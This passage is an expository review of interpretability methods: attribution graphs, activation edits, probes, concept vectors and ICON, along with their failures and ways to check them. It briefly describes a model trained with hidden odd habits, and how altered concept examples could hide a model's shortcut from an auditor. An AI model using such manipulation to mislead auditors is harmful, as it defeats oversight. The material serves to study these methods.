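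The algorithm divides each weight by the total entering its target. "Dallas" supplies 0.25 of the logit's input directly and 1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 through "Texas" and "say Austin", so its total influence is 0.625. "Capital" and the error node have an influence of 0.1875 each. About 81% of the influence therefore comes from words in the prompt, and the rest comes from an error node that nobody can interpret. In one graph of the 18-layer model, only 61% came from the prompt. Because the calculation uses the absolute values of the weights, a concept that lowers the logit can have as much influence as one that raises it.

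Pruning makes a graph readable but leaves out some of the computation. In one example, stricter pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55, and a score for how much of the computation it accounted for fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers then label the remaining features and combine similar ones by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin. According to the graph, the model used both the intermediate step through Texas and the memorised shortcut.

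### Testing the graph with edits

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by editing activations in Claude itself. They inhibited the Dallas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something other than a capital.

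In the most persuasive test, Lindsey and colleagues found the features for California by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. They then activated these features and inhibited the Texas ones on the original Dallas prompt, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". An edit that only made the activations abnormal could easily produce a wrong answer, but it would be unlikely to produce California's capital. The result is therefore good evidence that the model relied on an intermediate representation of Texas for this prompt.

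Other agreement between graphs and edits is less informative. The editing method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph's arrows. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several layers and use the one where the edit has the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed to match the graph in this way.

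A feature with only a weak arrow in the graph can still have a large effect when inhibited. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model whose training had given it several odd habits, including recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for these habits contributed only weakly, and features for recipes in general contributed more, but inhibiting the features for the habits changed the answer to "vegetables". The two measures can differ because an arrow's weight measures a feature's contribution at its actual activation, while inhibition pushes the activation well below zero.

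### How often the method is informative

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is their own judgement, but it suggests that someone who needs an explanation of a particular output will usually not get a satisfactory one. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

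Error nodes are one cause of failure. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model an erratically capitalized request for malware that searches for passwords, and it refused. They could not trace the source of the refusal because almost all the nodes on the words of the request were error nodes.

Holding the attention patterns fixed causes another problem. Asked in a multiple-choice question what year the Second World War ended, the model correctly answered "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show why the model chose that option, because the choice depends on the attention patterns.

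The graphs also leave out inactive features. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for famous people suppress them. If Claude invents an answer because of this suppression, the graph omits the features that would have prevented it, unless a researcher thinks to add them.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with the original model more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first. When they made the same edit in the replacement model and the original, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

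### Replications and criticism

Several groups have since built tools for attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe replications on open models. In Gemma-2-2B, a small and relatively weak model, the graph for a similar prompt again contained both the Texas step and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies the method to multilingual models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that also accept images, and there human experts derive the final circuit from each graph.

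The replications had similar problems. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that a graph often has too many error nodes to trace the important steps. They add that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead contain separate features for particular combinations of inputs, so a transcoder may break a single geometric structure into many pieces.

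A more basic criticism is that training can lead the transcoder to misrepresent the model's steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model that performs logical operations in known steps. The transcoder turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps. It can do this because a feature adds directly to the outputs of all later layers, so an early feature can supply what an intermediate one would have contributed. The training penalty on active features encourages this because it leaves fewer features active. A write-up of the project on the forum LessWrong adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders whose features contribute to only one layer sometimes implied a sharply different explanation of the same behaviour than cross-layer transcoders did.

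Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related effect when they asked the 18-layer model which country has Copenhagen as its capital. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer and also hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of research articles, gives a simpler example. A network can compute the absolute value of a number with two units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, but a transcoder trained on that network can use a different mechanism.

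If the criticism applies to Claude, the direct arrow from Dallas to Austin could be partly an artifact of the transcoder. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because replacing Texas with California in the original model changed the answer as predicted.

### Guessing what a direction stands for

To label a direction, a person usually reads the texts with the highest activations along it and looks for something they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the label can depend on which collection the texts come from. They examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The sentences with the highest activations from the question website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with the date of an event, and those from novels described people taking documents and business cards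 out of pockets and briefcases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Two annotators independently looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had high activations or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets chosen at random. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. A convincing label is weak evidence that a direction is special, because random directions get convincing labels about as often as neurons do.

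Part of their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection occupies its own region of the latent space, and a different group of sentences lies farthest along a given direction in each region. To find out whether any pattern held across collections, they tested whether a word became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. This was true of 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels, but of only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. They recommend checking every label on several datasets.

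Researchers who later worked on transcoders draw examples from several collections and also consider which tokens a feature promotes, but they still misinterpret some features. Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to find such errors in addition, where they could plot a feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature responded when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. From text examples alone, they had thought it responded to any sum ending in 5, including 7 + 8.

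Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Each feature that might be labelled "say 'during'" is active in only some of the contexts. Grouping such features by hand helps, but it takes time and relies on the analyst's judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work.

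### Why the same edit can work in one context and fail in another

Even a correctly labelled direction may not affect every output. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Editing them there changed the final word, but the same edit at any other token had no effect.

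Shafran and Geva (2026) explain such differences with a formula in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens that put the concept into words. Let p be the list of token probabilities, and let r be a list with 1 for each token that puts the concept into words and 0 for every other token. An edit adds a small amount of a direction v to the activations at one position. The logits then change by Jv per unit of the edit, where J is the table of the logits' gradients.

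A token's probability rises if its logit rises by more than the average, where the average weights each token by its probability. The change in the concept's total probability, per unit of v, is therefore the covariance of r and Jv under p. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the first factor *capacity*. It is large if the edit changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. The second factor, *responsiveness*, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. The third, *alignment*, is positive if the edit favours the concept's tokens over the others.

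Suppose the next token is "green", "blue" or "red", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the concept is green. The same direction can change the logits differently in two contexts:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logits (green, blue, red) | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Capacity | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Responsiveness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Alignment | 0.83 | −0.11 |
| Change in probability of "green", per unit | 0.26 | −0.04 |

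In the second context, the edit raises the logit for "green" but raises the logit for "blue" more, so "green" becomes less likely. Responsiveness is the same in both contexts because it doesn't depend on the edit. If "green" had a probability of only 0.001, its responsiveness would be 0.03, and even a well-aligned edit would have little effect.

#### Four models and 50 concepts

Shafran and Geva tested the formula in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their 50 concepts included geographic locations and expressions of trust. For each concept, they had another language model write texts with and without it. They then computed a difference of means and trained a linear classifier, which they call a *probe*, at five depths.

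Only a small part of the latent space had much capacity. The median effective number of sensitive directions ranged from 23 to 47 across models, or about 1% of all dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. The difference of means had 26% more capacity than the probe's direction. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier's weights can point away from the concept to cancel out distractors.

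As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by an edit went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Edits along random directions showed the same pattern, so the context, rather than the direction, seems to limit which words an edit can promote.

To study alignment, researchers calculated the direction that would best promote a concept separately for each of several contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When a direction from one context was used in another, it kept less than 10% of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

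One example of the combined effect uses the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Adding the direction for green at the final token had high capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. At the word "green", seven tokens earlier, the alignment was 0.88. Adding the direction there had 3.2 times the first-order effect on the probability of answering "green" that adding it at the final token had.

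The main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. For each concept, Shafran and Geva added the difference of means at one of the last eight positions and measured the change in the concept's probability. They then compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding the difference of means could make the concept less likely. When all three factors were low, the effect was almost zero.

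The formula implies that a small factor makes the effect small. The experiment shows that this holds for edits of the size people use, and that all the combinations occur in ordinary text. The exact percentages depend on the choice to compare the top and bottom quarters. The measure also counts only words that express the concept, so it would miss a change of tone that uses none of them.

A fixed direction can therefore matter for one of a model's outputs and not for another. A score from one prompt, or an average over many, doesn't establish that the model relied on the concept in a new case, so the analyst has to recompute it at the relevant token. A failed edit may mean that the direction is inaccurate, or that the concept can have little effect in that context. To explain a single token such as "Austin", r can mark that token alone. Responsiveness is then low if the model is almost certain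 of its answer, as with saturation in the network that predicted kidney injury.

#### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva use these results to train *causal probes*. They average the model's sensitivity to each direction over the example texts and select the directions with the highest averages (128 in the main comparison). They then train an ordinary probe but restrict its weights to combinations of those directions.

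To test the probes, the researchers added each direction at every step while the model continued 16 neutral openings, then scored the text for the concept and for fluency. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned therefore helped detect the concept but had little effect on the output.

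Causal probes often did only about as well as the difference of means, which is much simpler to compute. A causal probe improves capacity, but it is still a single direction based on an average, so it doesn't solve the problem that the best-aligned direction differs between contexts.

### Checking explanations against rewritten texts

Toker and colleagues test explanations by changing the text instead of the activations. Besides the artificial world of job candidates described earlier, their benchmark, LIBERTy, includes interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence, and forum posts about symptoms, from which it predicts a disease. GPT-4o writes each text from a list of facts, a fictional author's background and a template. The altered version keeps the same background and template. The true effect is again the difference between a model's predictions for the two versions.

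The paper compares methods on five language models using two measures. *Error distance* is how far the estimated effects are from the true ones, where 0 is perfect. *Order-faithfulness* is how often the explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.34 | 0.74 |
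| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

*Matching* looks for an existing text that resembles the original but has the changed fact. For example, to estimate the effect of less work experience, it finds a similar CV from a less experienced candidate and compares the model's predictions for the two CVs. The best version measured similarity using the activations of a separate model that the researchers trained on the same prediction task. This version's error was much lower for DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on that task (0.16), than for GPT-4o (0.48).

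Rewriting had beaten matching on CEBaB, an older benchmark of restaurant reviews in which people wrote the altered versions. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating such human edits, which change a concept in the text but not the other facts it would affect. In LIBERTy, rewriting ranked pairs of effects no better than chance.

*Linear erasure* removes from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. Toker and colleagues tested it only on the disease posts and only in open models. It could still be a good test of reliance despite its low score, because the altered text includes changes in other symptoms that erasing one symptom's representation may not reproduce.

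LIBERTy tests concept vectors only as a global explanation, by combining ConceptSHAP with TCAV. It therefore provides no evidence on whether a concept vector gives the right score for a single text. For DeBERTa-v3 on the disease posts, the three most important concepts were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. ConceptSHAP's top three were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness, while the best of the matching methods found all three correct concepts.

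## Whether a high score shows that the model relies on the concept

Toker and colleagues could tell that ConceptSHAP had ranked some symptoms wrongly only because they had access to altered versions of the disease posts. Most users have only the score, which can be high for a concept the network does not rely on.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

Some scores measure only whether a concept is present. A common one is a probe's accuracy at detecting the concept from a layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains how a probe can be accurate even when the concept has no effect on the output. The probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the concept, such as a word's frequency when the concept is its part of speech. Later layers may not use the information that the probe detects. A very flexible probe can also reach high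 accuracy by exploiting noise in activations that contain no information about the concept.

Probes can also miss an influence, so low probe accuracy does not prove that a layer's activations are irrelevant to the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects and computes separate activations for each patch of a picture. The researchers trained probes to read the count from the activations of patches that showed objects, and also exchanged these activations to see whether the model's answer changed. In the last layer, the probes read the count accurately, but exchanging the activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, exchanging them changed answers even though the probes recovered little about the count.

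A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's activations into features just before it answered "True" or "False". The researchers ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly they affected the difference between the two answers' logits. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer substantially more often than deleting the same number of random features or of features that ranked high only on the first list. The model's text stayed coherent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the flips.

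Gradient-based scores should avoid this problem, because the gradient along an unused direction is zero. But that helps only if the direction represents the named concept and nothing else, which is hard to ensure when concepts occur together.

### How a concept inherits another concept's score

Suppose a layer has a single activation, which depends only on a patient's sex, and that sex and income have a correlation of 0.6 in the data. Income on its own will then account for 0.6² = 36% of the activation's variance, even though the network computes nothing about income. A CAV for income will also be misleading. A layer with one activation has only one direction, so income gets the same vector and the same sensitivity as sex.

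Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced this error with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which all combinations were equally common, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" across several layers, but in the second, red also had a high score.

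The second network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red. Perfect accuracy suggests that the network could recognise striped triangles without red, but red might still have raised the logit in pictures that it would have classified correctly anyway. Editing the activations would have tested more directly whether the network used red.

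Each shape had only one colour, and the CAV for red pointed away from the CAVs for blue and green. A high score for "red" could therefore partly mean "not blue", just as a direction for "car" can partly mean "no tree".

The same entanglement occurs in real photographs. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment with celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The CAVs for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and editing generated faces along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair.

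### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Testing sex and income together would have avoided the error in the one-activation example, because income explains nothing more once sex is known. Rane and colleagues used this idea in ICON, a method they published in August 2026. It uses cases that people have labelled with many concepts to calculate how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the others are known. ICON also includes the outcome that the network predicts, such as a diagnosis, among the concepts, so that the others get no credit merely for being correlated with it.

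The calculation has three steps:

1. *Partial least squares*, a statistical method, finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that have the largest possible covariance. It subtracts what this pair accounts for and searches for the next pair, until a new one would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
2. For each pair, ICON takes the concepts in order of weight, starting with the largest, and adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts the weighted sum of activations. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that it explains beyond those before it.
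3. ICON adds up each concept's credit over all pairs and divides it by the layer's total variance. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

In the example, sex has a weight of 0.86 and income has 0.51, so sex comes first and gets 100% of the variance, and income gets 0%. If income came first, it would get 36% and sex would get 64%. The data do not determine how to divide variance that two concepts share, so ICON's rule is a convention. The rule reduces false alarms, but it can also shift credit from a concept that the network does use to a stronger, correlated one.

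#### Simulated images

To test ICON against a known answer, Rane and colleagues generated simple images of coloured shapes from equations involving 100 concepts. Only 15 affected the images. Another 60 had no effect but were correlated to varying degrees with one of those 15. The researchers trained 90 networks on the images and changed the concepts in the equations to determine how much of each layer's variance each concept caused. They then gave ICON and seven other methods 500 images and 30 of the concepts. In this table, an error of 0 means that a method recovered the true shares of variance exactly, and 1 means complete disagreement.

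| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last internal layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes assigned to the irrelevant concept rose by a factor of 8 to 12. With ICON, it rose by a factor of at most 1.2.

ICON's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the correct answer in it is a share of variance, the quantity ICON estimates. Probes and CAVs produce other kinds of numbers, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that converting these to shares accounts for part of those methods' error.

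Even a correct share of variance in an internal layer does not measure how much the model relies on a concept. Thirteen of the concepts were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome. Together they accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the logit, but only 1% to 2% at the logit. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers up to the output.

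#### A microscope that the classifier had never seen

The earlier experiment with a microscope lens compared two skin-lesion classifiers, one trained on pictures with the lens and one trained on pictures without it. Rane and colleagues also tested whether the methods would wrongly indicate that the second classifier relied on the lens. They pasted the lens into 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures in the test set, which raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Each method divided importance among nine diagnoses and nine artifacts, such as rulers and band-aids.

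In the last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% in every test set. Probes gave it up to 12%, and their figure rose with the correlation. The classifier had not changed, so the rise came entirely from the pictures used to examine it. Two CAV scores also stayed high, one based on an ordinary classifier's weights and the other on the difference of means.

The researchers then added timestamps to pictures with a lens and examined a classifier that had learned to use the lens but whose training images had no timestamps. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The difference of means gave it about 9%, and the ordinary CAV's result ranged from 0.5% to 11% across test sets. So the difference of means, which Pahde and colleagues recommend as less sensitive to distractors, can still attribute the effect of one concept to another that appears with it.

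Two features of this test limit what it shows about CAVs and the classifier. The CAV scores were versions of TCAV, which counts only the signs of the derivatives, so integrated gradients along the same vectors might have done better. Rane and colleagues also assume that an artifact has zero true importance if it was absent from the classifier's training data, but an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output even though the network has not learned to use it as a sign of anything.

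#### Estimating age from brain scans

For a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, the true importance of each concept was unknown. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and less than 1% to the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe also ranked employment status, sex, reaction time and household income highly, all of which the network could plausibly use as shortcuts.

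Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, which made eight distinct concepts, and checked them with two tests that use neither method. In the first, they selected participants so that a concept no longer correlated with age, which was possible for six of the eight. The network's error changed by at most 0.07 years for any of the six, compared with an average error of 2.9 years. In the second, they tested whether the prediction depended in any way on a concept after accounting for age and the other seven. They found small dependences on the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were ICON's top three after age, but none on employment status, which the probe had ranked first.

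The selection test did not cover employment status or scan date, because some age groups lacked the necessary participants. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold in the other test, so the exact match with ICON's top three depends partly on where the threshold was set. The evidence is stronger for the broader conclusion that the network made little use of the concepts that only the probe ranked highly.

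### Shortcuts that independent tests confirmed

Concept scores can also find a real problem. Rane and colleagues trained a network to tell from brain scans whether middle-aged and older people were binge drinkers. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but sex and binge drinking were correlated (0.23) in the data. ICON attributed more of the network's final output to sex than to any other concept, and binge drinking itself explained almost nothing more. The network's accuracy therefore may not show that heavy drinking leaves a visible trace in the brain.

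They then trained a new network on a similar number of people, chosen so that sex no longer correlated with drinking. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so two thirds of the advantage over guessing disappeared. This is good evidence because the test doesn't use concept directions or scores. However, it involves a different network, and it estimates how much accuracy the correlation made possible, not how sex affected any one person's prediction. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked body mass index and past addiction highly too, so its user would have had more false leads.

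The lens experiment gives similar evidence for a shortcut that the researchers planted, because the score rose with the classifiers' measured dependence on the lens. The researchers trained classifiers with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, and ICON's share for the lens at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. The lens accounted for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy in the classifier trained with it in 10% of the pictures, and for 7.0 points in the one trained with it in 90%.

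### From a dataset to one case

ICON divides up the variation between cases, so it cannot explain a single prediction. It can also give a rare concept a small share even if the concept strongly affects the predictions for the cases where it appears. Of about 25,000 skin photographs in the dataset, 184 show a band-aid. If a band-aid raised a logit by two standard deviations, it could decide the diagnosis in many of those 184 photographs, but it would account for only about 3% of the logit's variance over the whole dataset.

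The results still matter for local scores, because local scores use directions learned from the same kind of data. Suppose a photograph contains both a lens and a timestamp, and the CAV for "timestamp" points partly towards "lens". Removing the timestamp direction then also removes some of the lens, and the melanoma logit falls. The timestamp gets a high local score even though the classifier never learned to use timestamps. Integrated gradients and removal edits cannot correct this, because both take the direction as given.

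### When the layers disagree

Unlike ICON's shares, which are on the same scale in every layer, CAV scores have no common meaning across layers. Nicolson and colleagues found that the same concept can appear to favour a class in one layer and count against it in another. In a network trained on the artificial shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative one in the next layer they tested. In a network trained on photographs, stripes appeared to favour "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer they tested, but not in earlier layers. The classifiers behind the vectors were right more than 93% of the time for the shapes and 96% for the stripes, so poor detection of the concepts was not the cause.

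They explain this with a condition for two vectors to have the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between two layers, and let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors for a concept in the earlier and later layer. For every input with activations a in the earlier layer, it must be true that

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

Suppose f replaces negative numbers with zero and v₁ adds 1. Adding 1 to an activation of 1 raises the later layer's activation by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the later layer's activation at 0, so no single v₂ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact agreement requires f to be linear, except for a component that repeats with every step of v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. They suggest that the vectors represent different aspects of the same concept.

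The layers rarely split evenly over the direction of a concept's influence. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement), the average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for the photographs. But 23% of the individual results for the shapes and 14% for the photographs were at 0.5 or below, which with four layers would mean that at least one layer disagreed with the others. Someone who tests only one layer can't tell whether the layers disagree.

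Later work has tried to make scores more consistent between layers, or to measure how consistent they are. *GCAV* (2025) builds a global concept vector for use across layers. In one network, every tested concept had scored high for "zebra" at an intermediate layer. With the global vectors, scores varied much less between layers. *E-TCAV* (2026) defines the agreement between two layers as the average of 1 − |difference in TCAV score| over the concepts. For example, a concept that scores 0.9 at one layer and 0.2 at the other has an agreement of 0.3.

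Neither a stable score nor high agreement proves that the network relies on the concept. All the layers may share the same entanglement, and if a concept matters in different ways at different depths, smoothing the scores hides the differences. Nicolson and colleagues advise computing vectors for several layers. If the results conflict, reporting the conflict is more informative than picking one layer.

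### When the examples change the explanation

A concept score also depends on the labelled pictures used to learn the concept's direction. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two such collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same scene-classification network. For each of 32 concepts, they learned a CAV from each collection and compared the two vectors. The average cosine similarity was only 0.078, so on average the two vectors were almost at right angles. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

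The classifiers behind these vectors could detect the concepts reasonably well, so the vectors were not simply poor. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. A CAV also changes with the choice of random examples. Averaging over more of them can reduce that variation, but it cannot remove a difference between two collections.

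The explanations also differed. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a simpler method that predicts the network's answers from the labels of the concepts in each picture. For "hockey arena", the concepts included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but were a plaything and a road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels.

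#### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and showers suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this order, so they trained linear classifiers to detect the concepts from a network's activations and compared their scores with the scene network's scores on its classes. The scene network scored 43.3 out of 100 for "bathroom". The classifiers for the concepts that explained it scored 39.9 for toilet, 18.8 for shower, 12.6 for countertop, 11.1 for bathtub and 9.6 for screen door.

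Across the dataset, the median score was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for scenes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3 for concepts and 65.9 for species. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but that even doing so does not guarantee a correct explanation.

Their argument is persuasive for screen doors, but less so for toilets, whose score was close to the room's. A network could also use a rough cue, such as white curved porcelain, without being able to recognise every toilet a person would label. "Toilet" would then be an inaccurate name for something the network does rely on. Nicolson and colleagues met the same difficulty with a melanoma network. With random pictures for comparison, the classifiers for medical concepts were right only 50% to 65% of the time. With pictures that experts had labelled as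 lacking the concept, they were right 60% to 75% of the time, which is still a weak basis for explaining a diagnosis.

#### Examples altered on purpose

Someone can also deliberately alter the explanation without changing the network. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) shows that carefully chosen changes to a concept's example pictures can make polka dots seem important for recognising zebras, or stripes seem unimportant. A company that supplied both its model and the concept examples could in principle use such changes to hide a shortcut from an auditor.

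Brown and Kvinge conclude that safety-critical applications need to secure the interpretation process as well as the model. An auditor could collect the examples independently and compare the results with those from the supplied set. The comparison would also reveal accidental differences like those Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

A common test of an explanation is *simulatability*, which is how well a reader can predict the model's answers after studying the explanation. Tests with people are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as readers. The explanations covered text classifiers that sorted, for example, biographies by occupation or film reviews by sentiment.

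GPT-4o-mini, the main reader, first received a description of the task and, in some versions, a global explanation of the classifier. It then usually saw some texts and the classifier's answers, sometimes with a local explanation of each answer. Finally, it predicted the classifier's answers to new texts without explanations, which would have given the answers away. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the experiment for about $7.

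Explanations made no clear difference when the reader knew the names of the classes, probably because it could work out a person's occupation from the biography alone. Explanations clearly helped when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation helped most overall, followed by those from sparse autoencoders and from independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Two other standard ways of finding directions did worse than giving no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini produced similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues say there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

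Local explanations did not seem to help a reader who already had a global one. This does not show that they were wrong, because the test measures only what a reader learns about new cases from explained examples. Someone may still need a local explanation for the case it describes.

Studies with people are not much more encouraging. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to identify the concepts in a picture, then used the explanation to turn their choices into a prediction of which of four classes the network had chosen. With eight concepts, the prediction was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example pictures of each class. People recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when given eight to choose from but only 56.8% when given 32, so a longer explanation can be harder to use even if it is more complete.

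A simulatability test also cannot show whether a model relies on a concept. In the example of sex and income, the network used only sex, but knowing someone's income would still help a reader predict its output. An explanation based on income would therefore partly pass the test even though it names the wrong concept.

### Checking one local explanation

Tests that examine the model's own behaviour can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One tests whether the features named in an explanation are enough to preserve the prediction, and another tests whether removing them lowers it. They studied explanations based on input features, but the tests can also disagree about concepts. The earlier network recognises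 zebras by either stripes or a mane, so stripes alone are enough to preserve the prediction, but removing them doesn't change it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a test should justify the choice by what the explanation claims and how people will use it.

Suppose a network classifies a skin photograph as melanoma and "ruler" has the highest concept score. Someone could check in five steps whether the network relied on the ruler for this photograph:

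1. **Test the direction.** Measure how well it separates new photographs with and without rulers. Learn it again from a separate set of examples that resemble the network's training data, and with several random comparison sets. If the score changes sign or is no larger than the scores of random directions, the explanation has no support.
2. **Look for companions.** List what tends to appear with rulers, such as skin markings, and compare the directions. If a few hundred photographs have labels for these concepts, a joint analysis such as ICON can indicate whether "ruler" still explains anything in the last layers once the others are accounted for.
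3. **Repeat the score at several layers.** Report any change of sign, and give more weight to the layers near the output.
4. **Edit the activations for this photograph.** Remove the ruler direction and record the change in the logit, then make changes of the same size along random directions and along the directions of the companions. An average over other photographs is no substitute, because the same direction can have different effects in different contexts.
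5. **Change the photograph.** Paint out the ruler without touching the lesion, and see whether the output moves as the edit predicted. Painting over a similar area of plain skin helps to separate the effect of the ruler from that of the paint.

If the activation edit and the painted photograph both change the output by more than the comparisons do, that is good evidence that the network relied on the ruler for this photograph. If only the activation edit has an effect, the direction probably includes something besides the ruler. If only the painted photograph has an effect, the direction may miss part of how the network represents rulers, and the score should not be used to estimate how much the ruler mattered.

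## Using concepts to correct a prediction or a model

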